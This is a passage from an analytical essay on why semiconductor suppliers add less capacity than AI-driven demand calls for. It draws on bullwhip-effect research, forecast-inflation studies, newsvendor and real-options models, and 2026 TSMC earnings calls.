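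Leng and colleagues calculate from the fitted model that rises and falls with momentum account for an average of 75% of supply-chain volatility in American manufacturing. The share runs from 26% in the supply chain for sugar and confectionery to almost 100% in the one for navigational and medical instruments. These shares cover only the volatility caused by changes in consumer demand, not by other sources such as changes in productivity. The average also depends a good deal on the method. It was 48% in their March 2025 draft and 75% in their August 2026 draft, so the finding that momentum matters is more reliable than either figure.

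The results apply only partly to AI chips. The 25 industries sell consumer goods, and the semiconductor industry appears in the data only as one of their suppliers. The comparison of volatility along the chain excludes industries that mainly produce capital goods, as toolmakers do, because other forces, such as the acceleration principle, may drive their swings. The model also assumes that demand eventually returns to its normal level, but a lasting AI boom would raise that level.

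The model also leaves out stock that firms hold as a hedge. Its inventories are only goods on their way to the next user, and its firms plan for the demand they expect on average, however uncertain it is. A real toolmaker that feared a shortage of lenses might buy extra ones early in a boom and then stop buying while it used them up. The lens maker's orders would then rise earlier than in the model and fall further afterwards. But stock that the toolmaker already held would delay its first extra order.

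### When a boom looks like a fad

Leng and colleagues also consider honest, careful firms that can't tell whether a rise in demand will fade or gather pace. The best these firms can do is treat a fixed share, *K*, of every surprise as having momentum, then adjust as more sales figures come in. *K* depends on what usually happens in their market. It is close to 0 if most past surprises faded and close to 1 if most had momentum.

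After a surprise of one unit, firms expect demand *d* quarters ahead to be higher by 0.8^d × (1 + *dK*), if we ignore the discount. When *K* is 0 or 1, this gives the two columns of the previous table. When *K* is below 0.25, the expected rise gets smaller at every step up the chain. So in a market where fads are common, the suppliers furthest up the chain at first respond least to a boom, even if it later turns out to have momentum.

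The next table shows such a boom when *K* is 0.2. The supplier is four quarters from the final buyer, so each quarter it must plan for demand a year ahead. All figures are increases over normal demand.

| Quarters since the boom began | Final demand now | Final demand a year later | What the supplier plans for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.05 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.97 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.30 |
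| 3 | 2.05 | 1.68 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.51 | 1.29 |

At the start, the supplier plans for little more than a third of the extra demand coming. It raises its plans each quarter as sales keep beating its forecasts, and the plans peak in quarter 3. A supplier that recognised the boom immediately would have planned for the full 2.05 in quarter 0. The three-quarter delay between the two peaks comes entirely from uncertainty, since there is no idle capacity to use or stock to run down.

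The supplier could not have avoided this just by trusting surprises more. If it had treated 80% of every surprise as having momentum and the rise had turned out to be a fad, it would have planned a year ahead for an extra 1.72 units and sold 0.41.

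## Why do suppliers distrust the forecasts they are given?

Chip makers tell toolmakers what they expect to buy, often two years ahead. But orders swing more widely than sales, and a customer who fears a shortage has good reason to ask for more than it needs. Suppliers know this, so they often wait for stronger evidence that a boom will last before they act.

### Four ways orders come to differ from sales

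In the 1950s, MIT engineer Jay Forrester simulated chains of companies that order from one another. In a case based on General Electric's household appliances, a 10% rise in retail sales became a 51% rise in orders at the factory, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Jay Forrester's Shock to the System*. Retailers ordered extra to refill their stock, then ordered even more because deliveries took weeks. Distributors and wholesalers added to those orders in turn.

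Forrester blamed the companies' ordering rules. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, asked whether the bullwhip effect would appear even if every manager ordered sensibly. They began with a shop whose orders vary exactly as much as its sales. Its demand is stable, its supplier never runs out, placing an order costs nothing extra and the price never changes. Each week the shop reorders what it sold the week before. Dropping these conditions one at a time gave them four causes of the bullwhip effect:

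- Forecast updating: a firm that sells more than usual expects to keep doing so, and orders extra to hold more stock.
- Order batching: firms save up their needs and order once a month or once a quarter. Some manufacturers receive over 70% of a month's orders in its last week.
- Price changes: buyers stock up when the price is low and stop buying when it rises.
- Over-ordering in shortages: buyers who expect a supplier to ration its product ask for more than they need.

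The chip designer in the earlier example updated its forecast after sales rose and rebuilt its stock. Orders swing even more when a firm corrects its stock within a week instead of a year. Ehm, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The Bullwhip Effect in End-to-End Supply Chains*, give an example from the car industry, where customers often set stock targets in weeks of demand. A customer uses 100 chips a week and keeps 300 in stock, enough for three weeks. When its use doubles to 200 a week, it has 100 chips left after one week but wants 600, so it orders 500, five times its usual order. If its use later drops back to 100 a week, it orders nothing for three weeks.

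Toolmakers face an extreme form of order batching. Even if a chip maker's sales grow smoothly, the company adds capacity one fab at a time, so it may order hundreds of machines together and then few more until it builds the next fab.

Over-ordering damages trust the most. Suppose a supplier has 150 machines to sell and two customers who need 100 each. It divides the machines in proportion to their orders. If both customers order 100, each gets 75. If one orders 200 instead, it gets all 100 it needs and the honest customer gets 50. The honest customer will probably order 200 next time. Each then gets 75 again, but the supplier has orders for 400 machines when its customers need 200.

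Lee and colleagues proved that sensible buyers will exaggerate their orders under this kind of rationing, but only when they expect demand to exceed supply. Inflated orders are therefore most common in a boom, when suppliers most need to know how much to expand. Lee and colleagues concluded that the information value of such orders can be "little or even negative", and advised manufacturers to be very careful about using them to plan capacity.

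Buyers order more than they need even when they only expect a shortage. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, an article for managers by Lee and colleagues, describes several occasions in the 1980s when computer makers feared a shortage of DRAM. They placed duplicate orders with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the rest. Later, when Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, orders surged, and the company's managers could not tell how many reflected real demand. Many resellers cancelled their orders once the rationing ended, and Hewlett-Packard lost millions of dollars on surplus stock and unnecessary capacity.

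Lee and colleagues showed that the bullwhip effect can arise even when managers order sensibly, but they did not show that managers always do. In a classroom exercise called the beer game, four players run the stages of a supply chain and see only the orders from the next player down. John Sterman used the game as an experiment in 1989 and found that players tended to forget beer they had ordered but not yet received, and so ordered it again. Lee and colleagues replied that players who don't know the pattern of demand may be right to read a large order as a sign of more to come. But in the experiments reported in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2003), orders still swung more widely up the chain when the design ruled out the four causes. Poor judgment therefore probably adds to the swings that sensible ordering produces.

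### How much forecasting alone can add

Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, calculated how much forecast updating amplifies orders. They measured the swings by their variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Their firm forecasts demand by averaging its sales over the last *p* periods, and its supplier takes *L* periods to deliver. The result is:

order variance ÷ demand variance ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

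If deliveries take four weeks and the firm averages sales over eight weeks, the variance of its orders is at least 2.5 times the variance of its sales. Orders therefore swing at least 1.6 times as widely as sales, since 1.6 is roughly the square root of 2.5.

One unusual week shows where the 2.5 comes from. The firm normally sells 100 units a week and aims to have four weeks of forecast sales in stock or on the way. One week it sells 116. Its eight-week sales average rises by two, so its stock target rises by eight. It orders 124 units, 116 to replace what it sold and eight to meet the higher target. Eight weeks later the unusual week drops out of the average, so the target falls by eight and the firm orders 92. Sales differed from the usual 100 in one week, by 16, but orders differed in two, by 24 and 8. The squares of 24 and 8 add up to 640, which is 2.5 times the square of 16.

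The formula assumes that sales vary randomly around a fixed average, with no link between one week and the next. The firm doesn't know this average, so it mistakes some of the random variation for a change in demand. If it knew the average, it would keep its stock target fixed and order exactly what it sold. The formula also assumes that the lead time is constant, and that the firm brings its stock back to the target every week and can return any surplus for free. Free returns are unrealistic, but Chen and colleagues report that they make little difference in simulations. The formula gives the exact ratio if the firm holds no safety stock beyond its forecast needs, and a minimum if it does.

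Longer lead times make the problem worse. If deliveries take eight weeks instead of four, the ratio doubles from 2.5 to 5. The firm can bring it back to 2.5 by averaging 16 weeks of sales, but it will then take longer to notice a real boom.

The ratio also grows with each tier of the supply chain. In the table, every tier has a four-week lead time and averages eight weeks of data. One column shows the ratio when each supplier sees only its customer's orders, and the other shows it when every supplier sees sales to the final buyer.

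| Tiers of firms placing orders | Suppliers see only orders | Suppliers see final sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 8.5 |

Sharing sales figures almost halves the variance at the third tier, but most of the amplification remains because each firm still has to forecast and the lead times still add up. The model by Leng and colleagues showed that even perfect foresight would not remove every swing. The formula suits parts and chips, which firms use up and reorder, better than machines, where the acceleration principle matters more.

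Semiconductor companies show amplification of roughly this size. Among 238 companies from 2010 to 2020, the average bullwhip ratio was 2.77, where 1 would mean no amplification. The ratio was higher in companies that waited longer for their supplies, as the formula predicts, and lower in large companies and those with more seasonal demand. The average's closeness to the example's 2.5 means little, because the example's four and eight weeks are arbitrary. The average also doesn't separate exaggerated orders from batching, restocking or sensible preparation for growth. It describes individual companies, so it can't show how much a swing in orders grows between a cloud company and a maker of mirrors, and the data end before the AI boom.

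### Forecasts that customers can cancel

Chip makers give toolmakers forecasts of individual purchases, called soft orders. Each specifies a machine and a delivery date, but the chip maker can change the date or cancel without paying anything. To secure supply, a buyer may forecast more than it later buys, a practice called forecast inflation.

The most detailed evidence on how suppliers respond to forecasts comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005). It covers 3,031 orders that one of the largest chip makers placed with 78 equipment suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. The machines cost about $1.4 million on average, and the chip maker bought each type from only one supplier. It sent soft orders 24 months or more ahead, but usually made a firm order only three to six months before it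 wanted the machine. Building the machine took longer than that, so to deliver on time, a supplier had to start work while the order was still soft.

Starting early was risky because only 53.2% of the soft orders became firm. Delivery dates also changed. The chip maker first asked for one machine by 30 December 2000, then changed the date to 14 September, then to 16 August, and then back to 14 September. The supplier delivered it on 30 October.

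Terwiesch and colleagues measured forecast volatility by adding up all the changes to an order's delivery date, in either direction. An order that moved two months earlier and then three months later had a volatility of five months. The average order's was 3.76 months. To measure the buyer's reputation, they averaged volatility over the soft orders each supplier had received in the previous three months. They measured forecast inflation as cancellations as a share of all the supplier's orders from the buyer over the same three months.

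They then estimated how each measure related to the time between a firm order and delivery. They allowed for the machine's price, its destination, whether it used new technology, how soon the buyer had asked for it, and congestion, since one late order at a supplier tends to delay the next. An upturn here means a period when new orders for chip-making equipment exceeded shipments.

| What the buyer had done | Longer delivery time |
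|---|---|
| Moved this order's date by one more month | about 8 days |
| Moved the dates of recent orders by one more month on average | about 5 days |
| Cancelled 45% of recent orders instead of none, in a downturn | about 7 days |
| Cancelled 45% of recent orders instead of none, in an upturn | about 72 days |

Cancellations during an upturn have by far the largest effect. The supplier then has other customers waiting, so it loses a sale elsewhere when it works on an order that may disappear. The exact number of days is uncertain because the paper describes it inconsistently. The paper's summary figure of 1.59 days for each percentage point of cancellations fits only upturns. The same calculation gives about 0.14 days in downturns.

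The paper also draws the doubtful conclusion that a buyer's general reputation matters more than changes to the order in question. The two estimates are nearly equal in the full model, and changes to the order have the larger effect when measured in days.

The chip maker in turn cancelled more orders from suppliers that had delivered late. Each month of lateness raised the likelihood of cancellation by about five percentage points, at the average cancellation rate. The paper's text incorrectly gives the increase as 19 percentage points per week, but its estimate is 0.19 per month on a log-odds scale.

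Terwiesch and colleagues compare the relationship between buyer and supplier to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. The buyer cooperates by forecasting honestly, and the supplier by starting work based on the forecast. Players often settle on "tit for tat", cooperating until the other side cheats and then retaliating. The supplier retaliates by starting work late, and the buyer by inflating its next forecasts.

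The figures fit this account, but other explanations are possible. A buyer may inflate its forecasts to a slow supplier to protect itself, without meaning to punish the supplier. It may also cancel orders that it forecast honestly. The data run into 2001, when the chip market slumped, and a customer whose sales collapse will cancel machines it intended to buy. The difference may hardly matter to the supplier, which loses the order either way. The buyer in the study was also unusually powerful, so a smaller chip maker might not have been able to cancel so freely.

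### Why a toolmaker prefers to start late

*Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Cohen, Ho and colleagues, 2003) studied one large toolmaker and its largest customer. The customer cancelled 43 of 143 soft orders and changed the delivery dates of 76 of the other 100. The toolmaker took about four and a half months to build a machine.

The toolmaker would not have said what a late delivery or a cancellation cost it, so Cohen and colleagues inferred these costs from the dates when it started work on its machines. They assumed that it chose those dates to keep its costs as low as possible, then calculated which costs would explain them. Compared with a late delivery, the toolmaker behaved as if a cancellation cost about twice as much and storing a machine finished early cost about three times as much. They concluded that it largely ignored the soft orders.

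This makes little sense for the two companies together. A machine that is ready early only takes up space and ties up money, while a late one can hold up a fab, at a cost that industry observers quoted by Terwiesch and colleagues put at more than $100,000 an hour. But the customer bears most of the cost of lateness, and the toolmaker bears the cost of starting too soon. The estimates depend on the assumption that the toolmaker acted rationally, and come from a single pair of companies. Still, they help explain why a better computer system for sharing forecasts, which this customer already had, would not be enough.

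### Why orders overreact while capacity underreacts

In a boom, customers can order more than they need while suppliers add too little capacity. A supplier that believed the inflated orders would build too much, so one that expects exaggeration discounts them. But it can't know how much the orders are exaggerated, so it may discount them too much and build too little.

Suppose a toolmaker usually sells 100 machines a year, and its customers now forecast 200. When they made similar forecasts in the past, they needed 150 machines half the time. The other half, they needed only 110 and had exaggerated out of fear of a shortage. The toolmaker can't tell which case this is, so it plans for the average, 130.

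| | Normal year | Real boom | Shortage scare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers forecast | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Customers need | 100 | 150 | 110 |
| Toolmaker plans for | 100 | 130 | 130 |

In a real boom, the customer's forecast rises by 100%, its need by 50% and the toolmaker's planned output by 30%. The customer forecasts too much and the toolmaker plans too little, each because of what it expects the other to do. In a scare, the same plan leaves the toolmaker with the capacity to build 20 machines that nobody wants, which will make it more cautious next time.

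The discount also penalises honest customers. The toolmaker is planning for 65% of what its customers forecast, so if a chip maker needs 15 machines and forecasts 15, the toolmaker will plan for fewer than ten. To get the 15 it needs into the toolmaker's plan, the chip maker would have to forecast 23. Even a chip maker that would rather be honest therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and the exaggeration confirms the toolmaker's suspicions.

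When a toolmaker distrusts a forecast, it adds capacity later as well as adding less. A soft order can give it two years' notice, while a firm order gives three to six months. If the toolmaker needs 12 months to add capacity, acting on the soft order would make the capacity ready a year before the customer wants the machine, while waiting for the firm order would make it six to nine months late. An early warning can make up for much of the signal delay, but only if the toolmaker believes it.

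The two studies of soft orders examined when suppliers began building individual machines, not when they enlarged their factories. Suppliers are probably even more cautious about enlarging factories, since a toolmaker can sometimes sell a cancelled machine to another customer but can't easily get rid of an unneeded workshop. Cohen and colleagues mention a case closer to factory expansion. In 1997 Boeing forecast strong growth, but its suppliers apparently did not believe it, and the resulting shortages of parts delayed production of the 747. Their caution looked wise a year later, after the Asian financial crisis.

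Buyers still exaggerate their demand. Ulrich, Mester and colleagues, who work for the chip makers Infineon and NXP, call the excess "tactical demand" in *True Demand Framework for Demand and Inventory Transparency within Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2025) and link it to the chip shortage during the COVID-19 pandemic. They propose a monthly survey of demand and stocks that encrypts each company's answers and publishes only totals. Suppliers could not use a company's answers to decide how much to deliver to it, so the company would gain nothing by inflating them. They acknowledge that some companies might still try to manipulate the results.

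The chip maker in the study by Terwiesch and colleagues took a simpler approach and began giving its forecasts as ranges, according to a 2004 draft of the paper. A forecast of five to ten machines shows the supplier how uncertain the customer is, and the customer doesn't have to revise it every time its plans change slightly. The customer can still inflate the range, though, unless a contract makes it pay for what it doesn't buy.

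According to *Sharing forecast information in a supply chain* (Ren, 2003), honest forecasts are more likely when an industry is stable, when firms value long relationships and when exaggeration is easy to detect. Chip makers and toolmakers have long relationships because each has few alternatives to the other. But their industry is unstable, and exaggeration is hard to detect. When a chip maker cancels 20 machines in a slump, the toolmaker can't tell whether the chip maker ever needed them.

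## Why do firms add less capacity than their customers ask for?

A supplier can believe a customer's forecast is honest and still build less than the customer wants. It may doubt that the customer's boom will last. It may have more to lose from an empty fab than from a missed sale, or lose very little by keeping customers waiting. Any of these can lengthen the decision delay and make the expansion smaller.

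### Weighing an empty fab against a missed sale

The newsvendor problem takes its name from a seller who has to buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose a paper costs 70 cents and sells for a dollar. Each paper too few costs the seller 30 cents in lost profit, and each paper too many wastes 70 cents. An extra copy is worth buying as long as the chance of selling it, times 30 cents, is greater than the chance of being stuck with it, times 70 cents. The seller should stop at the number of papers that will cover demand with this probability:

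Cu ÷ (Cu + Co)

Cu is the cost of having one unit too few, and Co is the cost of having one too many. Here the ratio is 0.3, so the seller should stock enough papers to meet demand on 30% of days and sell out on the rest.

The rule also applies to capacity. Suppose a foundry expects demand to follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, so that demand falls between 80 and 120 about two thirds of the time. A foundry with a ratio of 0.3 should build capacity for about 90 units, and one with a ratio of 0.75 should build for about 113. The last column shows the results for a standard deviation of 40.

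| Cu ÷ (Cu + Co) | Units to build, standard deviation 20 | Units to build, standard deviation 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 | 79 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 113 | 127 |

Uncertainty makes a firm build less only if spare capacity costs it more than a shortage does. That may not be true of TSMC. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC forecast a gross margin of about 66% for the next quarter, which would leave $66 of every $100 in sales after manufacturing costs. Most of those costs are for machines and buildings, which TSMC must pay for whether or not it uses them. If we treat the full $34 of manufacturing costs as lost when capacity stands idle, the ratio is 0.66 and TSMC should build 108 units, more than it expects to sell.

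This is a rough estimate. New capacity earns less than old capacity at first. TSMC expected its newest process, 2nm, to lower its gross margin by three or four percentage points in the second half of 2026. A glut would also push down the price of everything else TSMC sells. But a firm with such high margins needs another reason to build less than it expects to sell.

### Small cuts at every tier

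Modest caution at each tier can add up to a large shortfall. Suppose cloud companies want 100 units of new capacity, and each of four tiers of suppliers plans for only 90% of what its customer asks for. The chip designer orders 90 units, the foundry plans for 81, the toolmaker for 73 and the sub-supplier for 66. Because chips need all their inputs in fixed proportions, the whole chain can eventually add only 66 units.

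The shortage of finished chips would be smaller than the shortfall in the expansion, because the cuts apply only to the added capacity. If the industry already makes 100 units and customers want 150, building 66% of the extra 50 brings output to 133, which is 11% below demand. The cuts compound only if each supplier plans from its own customer's order. If all four suppliers could see the original request and each built 90% of it, the expansion would fall short by 10%.

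A firm also has no reason to build more capacity than the most limited tier of the supply chain can support. A packaging company that expects foundries to add only 81 units would waste money by adding 90. A firm may therefore hold back because it doubts that other suppliers will expand enough, even if it has no doubts about the final customer.

### The value of waiting

Unlike a newspaper seller, who has to order the day's papers in the morning, a foundry can often wait and learn more before deciding. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion. In a year it will be clear whether the boom is lasting, which would make the fab worth $30 billion, or fading, which would make it worth $14 billion. The two are equally likely. Building now also brings in an extra year of profit, worth $1 billion. Ignoring interest, the expected gain from building now is $3 billion, because the fab is worth $22 billion on average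 and the extra year adds $1 billion. If the foundry waits, it builds only after good news, so it has an even chance of gaining $10 billion, for an expected gain of $5 billion. It should therefore wait, even though it could expect a profit from building now.

Economists call this the option value of waiting. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the general rule in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, and Pindyck's survey *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* explains how it depends on market conditions. A firm should invest once the value of the project, V, reaches a certain multiple of its cost, I:

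V ≥ β ÷ (β − 1) × I

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²]

The formula for β has three inputs:

- r is the discount rate, the yearly return the firm could earn on a safe investment.
- δ is the payout rate, the profit a finished project earns each year as a share of its value. The firm gives this up while it waits.
- σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in the project's value.

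β measures how strongly the opportunity to invest responds to good news. If the project's value rises by 1%, the opportunity becomes β% more valuable. The closer β is to 1, the longer the firm should hold out.

The table uses a discount rate and a payout rate of 4%. Its last column shows how long a firm following the rule would wait before deciding to build a fab that is worth 1.2 times its cost when a boom starts and turns out to gain 25% in value each year.

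| Volatility | β | Value needed, as a multiple of cost | Value needed for a $20 billion fab | Wait before investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.37 | 1.4 | $28 billion | 0.8 years |
| 20% | 2.00 | 2.0 | $40 billion | 2.3 years |
| 40% | 1.37 | 3.7 | $75 billion | 5.1 years |

At 40% volatility, the foundry would wait five years to start a fab that was already worth building on the first day. High profits shorten the wait because the foundry loses more profit by delaying. With a payout rate of 8% and volatility of 20%, the required multiple drops from 2 to 1.4.

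These figures probably overstate how long a chip maker should wait, because the rule assumes that nobody else can take the opportunity and that the project starts earning money as soon as the firm pays for it. The rule also assumes that the firm can't get any of its money back, which is closer to the truth for a fab.

### How building delays and rivals change the answer

In 1996, Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed that long construction times can give a firm a reason to start building sooner. In their model, the firm has to commit well before it can produce anything, but it can abandon the project if the market turns out badly.

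In the earlier example, waiting cost the foundry $1 billion because it gave up the coming year's profit. If the fab takes three years to build, the foundry instead gives up a year of profit three years from now, when the boom may be much bigger. Suppose the fab would earn $8 billion in that year if the boom lasts and nothing if it fades, or $4 billion on average. Building now is then worth $6 billion and waiting is still worth $5 billion, so the foundry should build now.

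More uncertainty can strengthen the case for building early. If the fab is equally likely to earn $12 billion that year or lose $4 billion, the average is still $4 billion. But the foundry could avoid the loss by shutting the fab, which raises the average to $6 billion. Uncertainty also makes it more valuable to wait for information, so the overall effect can go either way. *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, which reworks Bar-Ilan and Strange's model, finds that uncertainty discourages investment when the delay is short. When the delay is long enough, the profit a firm requires before investing first rises with uncertainty and then falls. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* finds that with a long enough delay and a discount rate of zero, a firm should build as much, and as early, as if it knew the future. A zero discount rate is unrealistic for a company spending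 tens of billions of dollars a year.

Fabs fit this argument fairly well in their early stages. A foundry that has built only the shell can still hold back most of its money if demand weakens. It has less freedom if it has to order machines early because of long lead times.

Rivals also make waiting less attractive. If a competitor has a 50% chance of building first and taking the orders, waiting in the first example is worth $2.5 billion instead of $5 billion, so the foundry should build at once.

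Evidence from other industries suggests that, on the whole, firms invest less when they face more uncertainty. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) found this among American manufacturers. Pindyck and Solimano's *Economic Instability and Aggregate Investment* found the same across a group of countries, although the effect was moderate and was largest in developing ones. Both results average over many kinds of investment, most of which take less time to complete than a fab, so they don't rule out Bar-Ilan and Strange's effect in the chip industry.

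The effect of uncertainty on investment also depends on whether a firm can learn what it needs to know by waiting. Crouzet and Eberly give the example of a drug company, which can find out whether a drug works only by running trials. Uncertainty can increase the company's investment, because it can stop if the results are bad. A newcomer to chip making is in a similar position, since it can't know whether its process will work until it tries. An established foundry mostly wants to know how many chips people will buy, which it can learn by waiting.

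### Does belief in AI fade along the chain?

In March 2026, Patel gave a simpler explanation. He said suppliers don't believe AI will need as much computing as its developers think. In his account, OpenAI and Anthropic know they need some amount, X. Nvidia is a little less convinced and builds "X - 1". Each supplier further up the chain is less convinced than its customer and builds a little less, and some build only half of X. Patel said people in the industry regularly told SemiAnalysis its forecasts were far too high, and when those forecasts came true, they said the next year's were too high.

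Patel's main example is Google. He says Anthropic arranged to buy about a million TPUs in the third quarter of 2025, before Google's leaders had realised how much computing they would need themselves. When Google later asked TSMC for more chips, TSMC was sold out and could offer perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026. Patel admitted that he had pieced this account together from data on wafer orders and data centres. If it is right, Google's doubt about how much computing it would need delayed its orders to TSMC.

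Other parts of the same interview suggest that financial risk matters as well as belief. Patel said that Anthropic had bought less computing than it could have because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not want to risk bankruptcy if revenue grew more slowly than expected. Amodei expects extremely capable AI within a few years, so Anthropic's restraint can't come from doubting the technology. Patel also said that suppliers refused to sign contracts with OpenAI for about four months because it did not have the money, then changed their minds after it raised more. Those suppliers may have believed that OpenAI needed the computing and doubted only that it could pay.

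Patel's firm sells forecasts of AI demand, and he is judging other companies' beliefs from outside. His account is still useful. If suppliers disbelieve their customers, their own forecasts should repeatedly turn out too low, which the newsvendor rule does not predict.

### What TSMC says about its caution

In January 2026, TSMC planned to spend between $52 billion and $56 billion that year. When an analyst asked whether the demand was real, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, replied, "I'm also very nervous about it" (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He said careless spending on that scale would be "a big disaster". Wei had spent three or four months talking to customers and to the cloud companies that buy from them. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked their finances and found them "very rich".

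By July, TSMC had raised its budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, but Wei was still discounting what customers told him. He said he believed each customer was telling the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". Unlike forecast inflation, this problem doesn't require anyone to exaggerate. If two chip designers each honestly expect to win 60% of a market, a foundry that adds up their forecasts will plan for 120% of it, so it makes sense for the foundry to build less than the total.

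TSMC also checked whether its customers would be able to use the chips. Wei said in July that the company was following the progress of data centres so that its chips would not end up in storage. By October it had sent teams to inspect construction sites and power supplies in the United States. 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* that TSMC's estimate of demand still exceeded supply after the company had allowed for power and customers' finances, and that it expected supply to be even tighter in 2027.

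This makes disbelief a poor explanation for TSMC's shortage by late 2026. It is weaker evidence about earlier years, when TSMC made the decisions that determined its 2026 capacity. Wei said in January that the year's spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027.

TSMC's published forecasts were too low. In January it expected its 2026 revenue to grow by close to 30%. It raised this to slightly above 40% in July and to 44% in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). This seems to fit Patel's account, but TSMC may have underestimated its own output more than its customers' demand, because a foundry's sales in a shortage depend on how much it can make. It was converting 5nm machines to 3nm work and getting more wafers out of existing fabs. Companies also tend to publish forecasts they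 are confident of beating, and Wei said that TSMC "used to be conservative".

TSMC's capital spending has stayed a fairly steady share of its revenue. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* puts that share at around 30% over three years. By the company's own figures, it was about 34% in 2025 and would be about 35% under the October plan for 2026. A firm that spends a steady share of its revenue expands in step with its current sales, even if it expects much higher sales later. TSMC's shareholders may prefer this approach. S&P Global (2026) reported that the company's shares fell after the July announcement as investors focused on the increase in spending.

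In July, TSMC said it did not expect a shortage of machines to delay its plans. If that was right, TSMC largely chose its own pace of expansion, although it may have based its plans on the machines it knew it could get.

### Memory makers and the fear of another glut

Memory makers had a more recent reason for caution. According to Patel, they lost money in 2023 and built no new fabs for three or four years because prices were so low. He says SemiAnalysis began arguing in 2024 that AI models which reason at length would need much more memory. Memory prices took about a year to reflect this, and the makers took another three to six months to start building fabs.

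How much of that time counts as decision delay depends on when the memory makers saw the demand coming. If they saw it as early as SemiAnalysis did, they spent well over a year deciding. If they first saw it in higher prices, they decided in less than six months, and most of the time was signal delay. Patel's dates don't show which happened, but they suggest that the memory makers wanted to see high prices before they committed money.

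Elon Musk made a similar complaint about the whole industry when he announced Terafab, his proposed chip factory. In *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*, van Gerven (2026) reports that Musk thinks Samsung, TSMC and Micron are comfortable expanding only up to a rate much lower than he would like. Van Gerven suggests that past booms and busts may have made chip makers overcautious, at least in the view of the big technology companies.

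### What a firm loses when its customers have to wait

A supplier with few rivals can gain from a shortage by raising its prices. Suppose two memory makers each sell 50 units at $10, and each unit costs $6 to make. Each earns $200. If one makes ten fewer units and the price rises to $13, it earns $280 from the 40 units it still sells. Its rival earns $350 without cutting output, and would earn even more by producing a little extra. Cutting output is therefore profitable only if the other firm can't or won't make up the missing units, which is likely when its fabs are already full.

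Memory prices rose steeply. In July 2026 Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. But high prices don't prove that memory makers kept capacity low on purpose, because an unplanned shortage would have raised prices too.

TSMC has used its pricing power less. Wei said that raising prices fourfold or fivefold would drive customers out of business, and its finance chief said in January that recent price rises had only covered higher costs. S&P Global found that analysts expected TSMC's growth to come mainly from selling more wafers and running its fabs fuller. TSMC does benefit from scarcity through fuller fabs. Its finance chief credited the company's high profits partly to full fabs, and the full fabs partly to its "disciplined approach" to planning capacity.

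*TSMC Risk*, an essay in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, makes a different argument about market power, calling TSMC "extremely rational" for holding back on new capacity. Most of a foundry's costs come from its fabs and machines, and those costs remain if demand collapses. If TSMC builds too little, the cloud companies lose potential revenue but have no other supplier to turn to. The essay concludes that TSMC has passed the risk of a shortage on to its customers, and that only the threat of losing them to Samsung or Intel would make it build more.

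The newsvendor rule shows how much this could matter. In the estimate for TSMC, the company loses every order it can't fill. If 80% of those customers instead wait and buy later, and TSMC loses nothing on them, a missing unit costs it only $13, and it should build 88 units instead of 108. The table also includes a case that counts the customers' losses, assuming that every $100 of missing wafers costs chip designers and cloud companies $200 in profit.

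| Whose losses count | One unit too few | One unit too many | Units to build | Build an extra unit if the chance of needing it is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry, if it loses every unfilled order | $66 | $34 | 108 | 34% |
| Foundry, if 80% of customers wait | $13 | $34 | 88 | 72% |
| Foundry and its customers together | $266 | $34 | 124 | 11% |

The foundry in the middle row makes the same forecast as the others and sells at the same price, but it builds less because its customers will still be there next year. Market power and prudence are therefore hard to separate, since a foundry without strong rivals loses little by being cautious.

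TSMC's customers find it hard to leave. Wei said in July that changing foundries takes about five years, because a customer has to learn the new technology, test it, prepare capacity and increase production. He also welcomed a competing packaging technology, because TSMC's packaging lines were so full that they were limiting its customers' growth. That suggests TSMC was not worried about losing business, although it earns most of its money from wafers and more packaging elsewhere would help it sell them.

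TSMC also says it considers competition. In June, Wei said the company was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). On its October 2026 earnings call, he said TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. But *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reported that people in the supply chain took the same call as an increasingly open assertion of the company's bargaining power.

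Market power explains ASML's behavior less easily. The company has a monopoly in EUV machines, yet its chief executive told investors in April that it would avoid becoming the bottleneck "by all possible means", van Gerven reports. The chief executive called this essential to keeping ASML's position. A monopolist may worry that a long shortage will push customers to look for another technology or bring in a new competitor.

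### Telling disbelief, prudence and market power apart

Any of these reasons could explain why a firm builds 90 units when its customers ask for 100, but they lead to different predictions about what would persuade it to build more.

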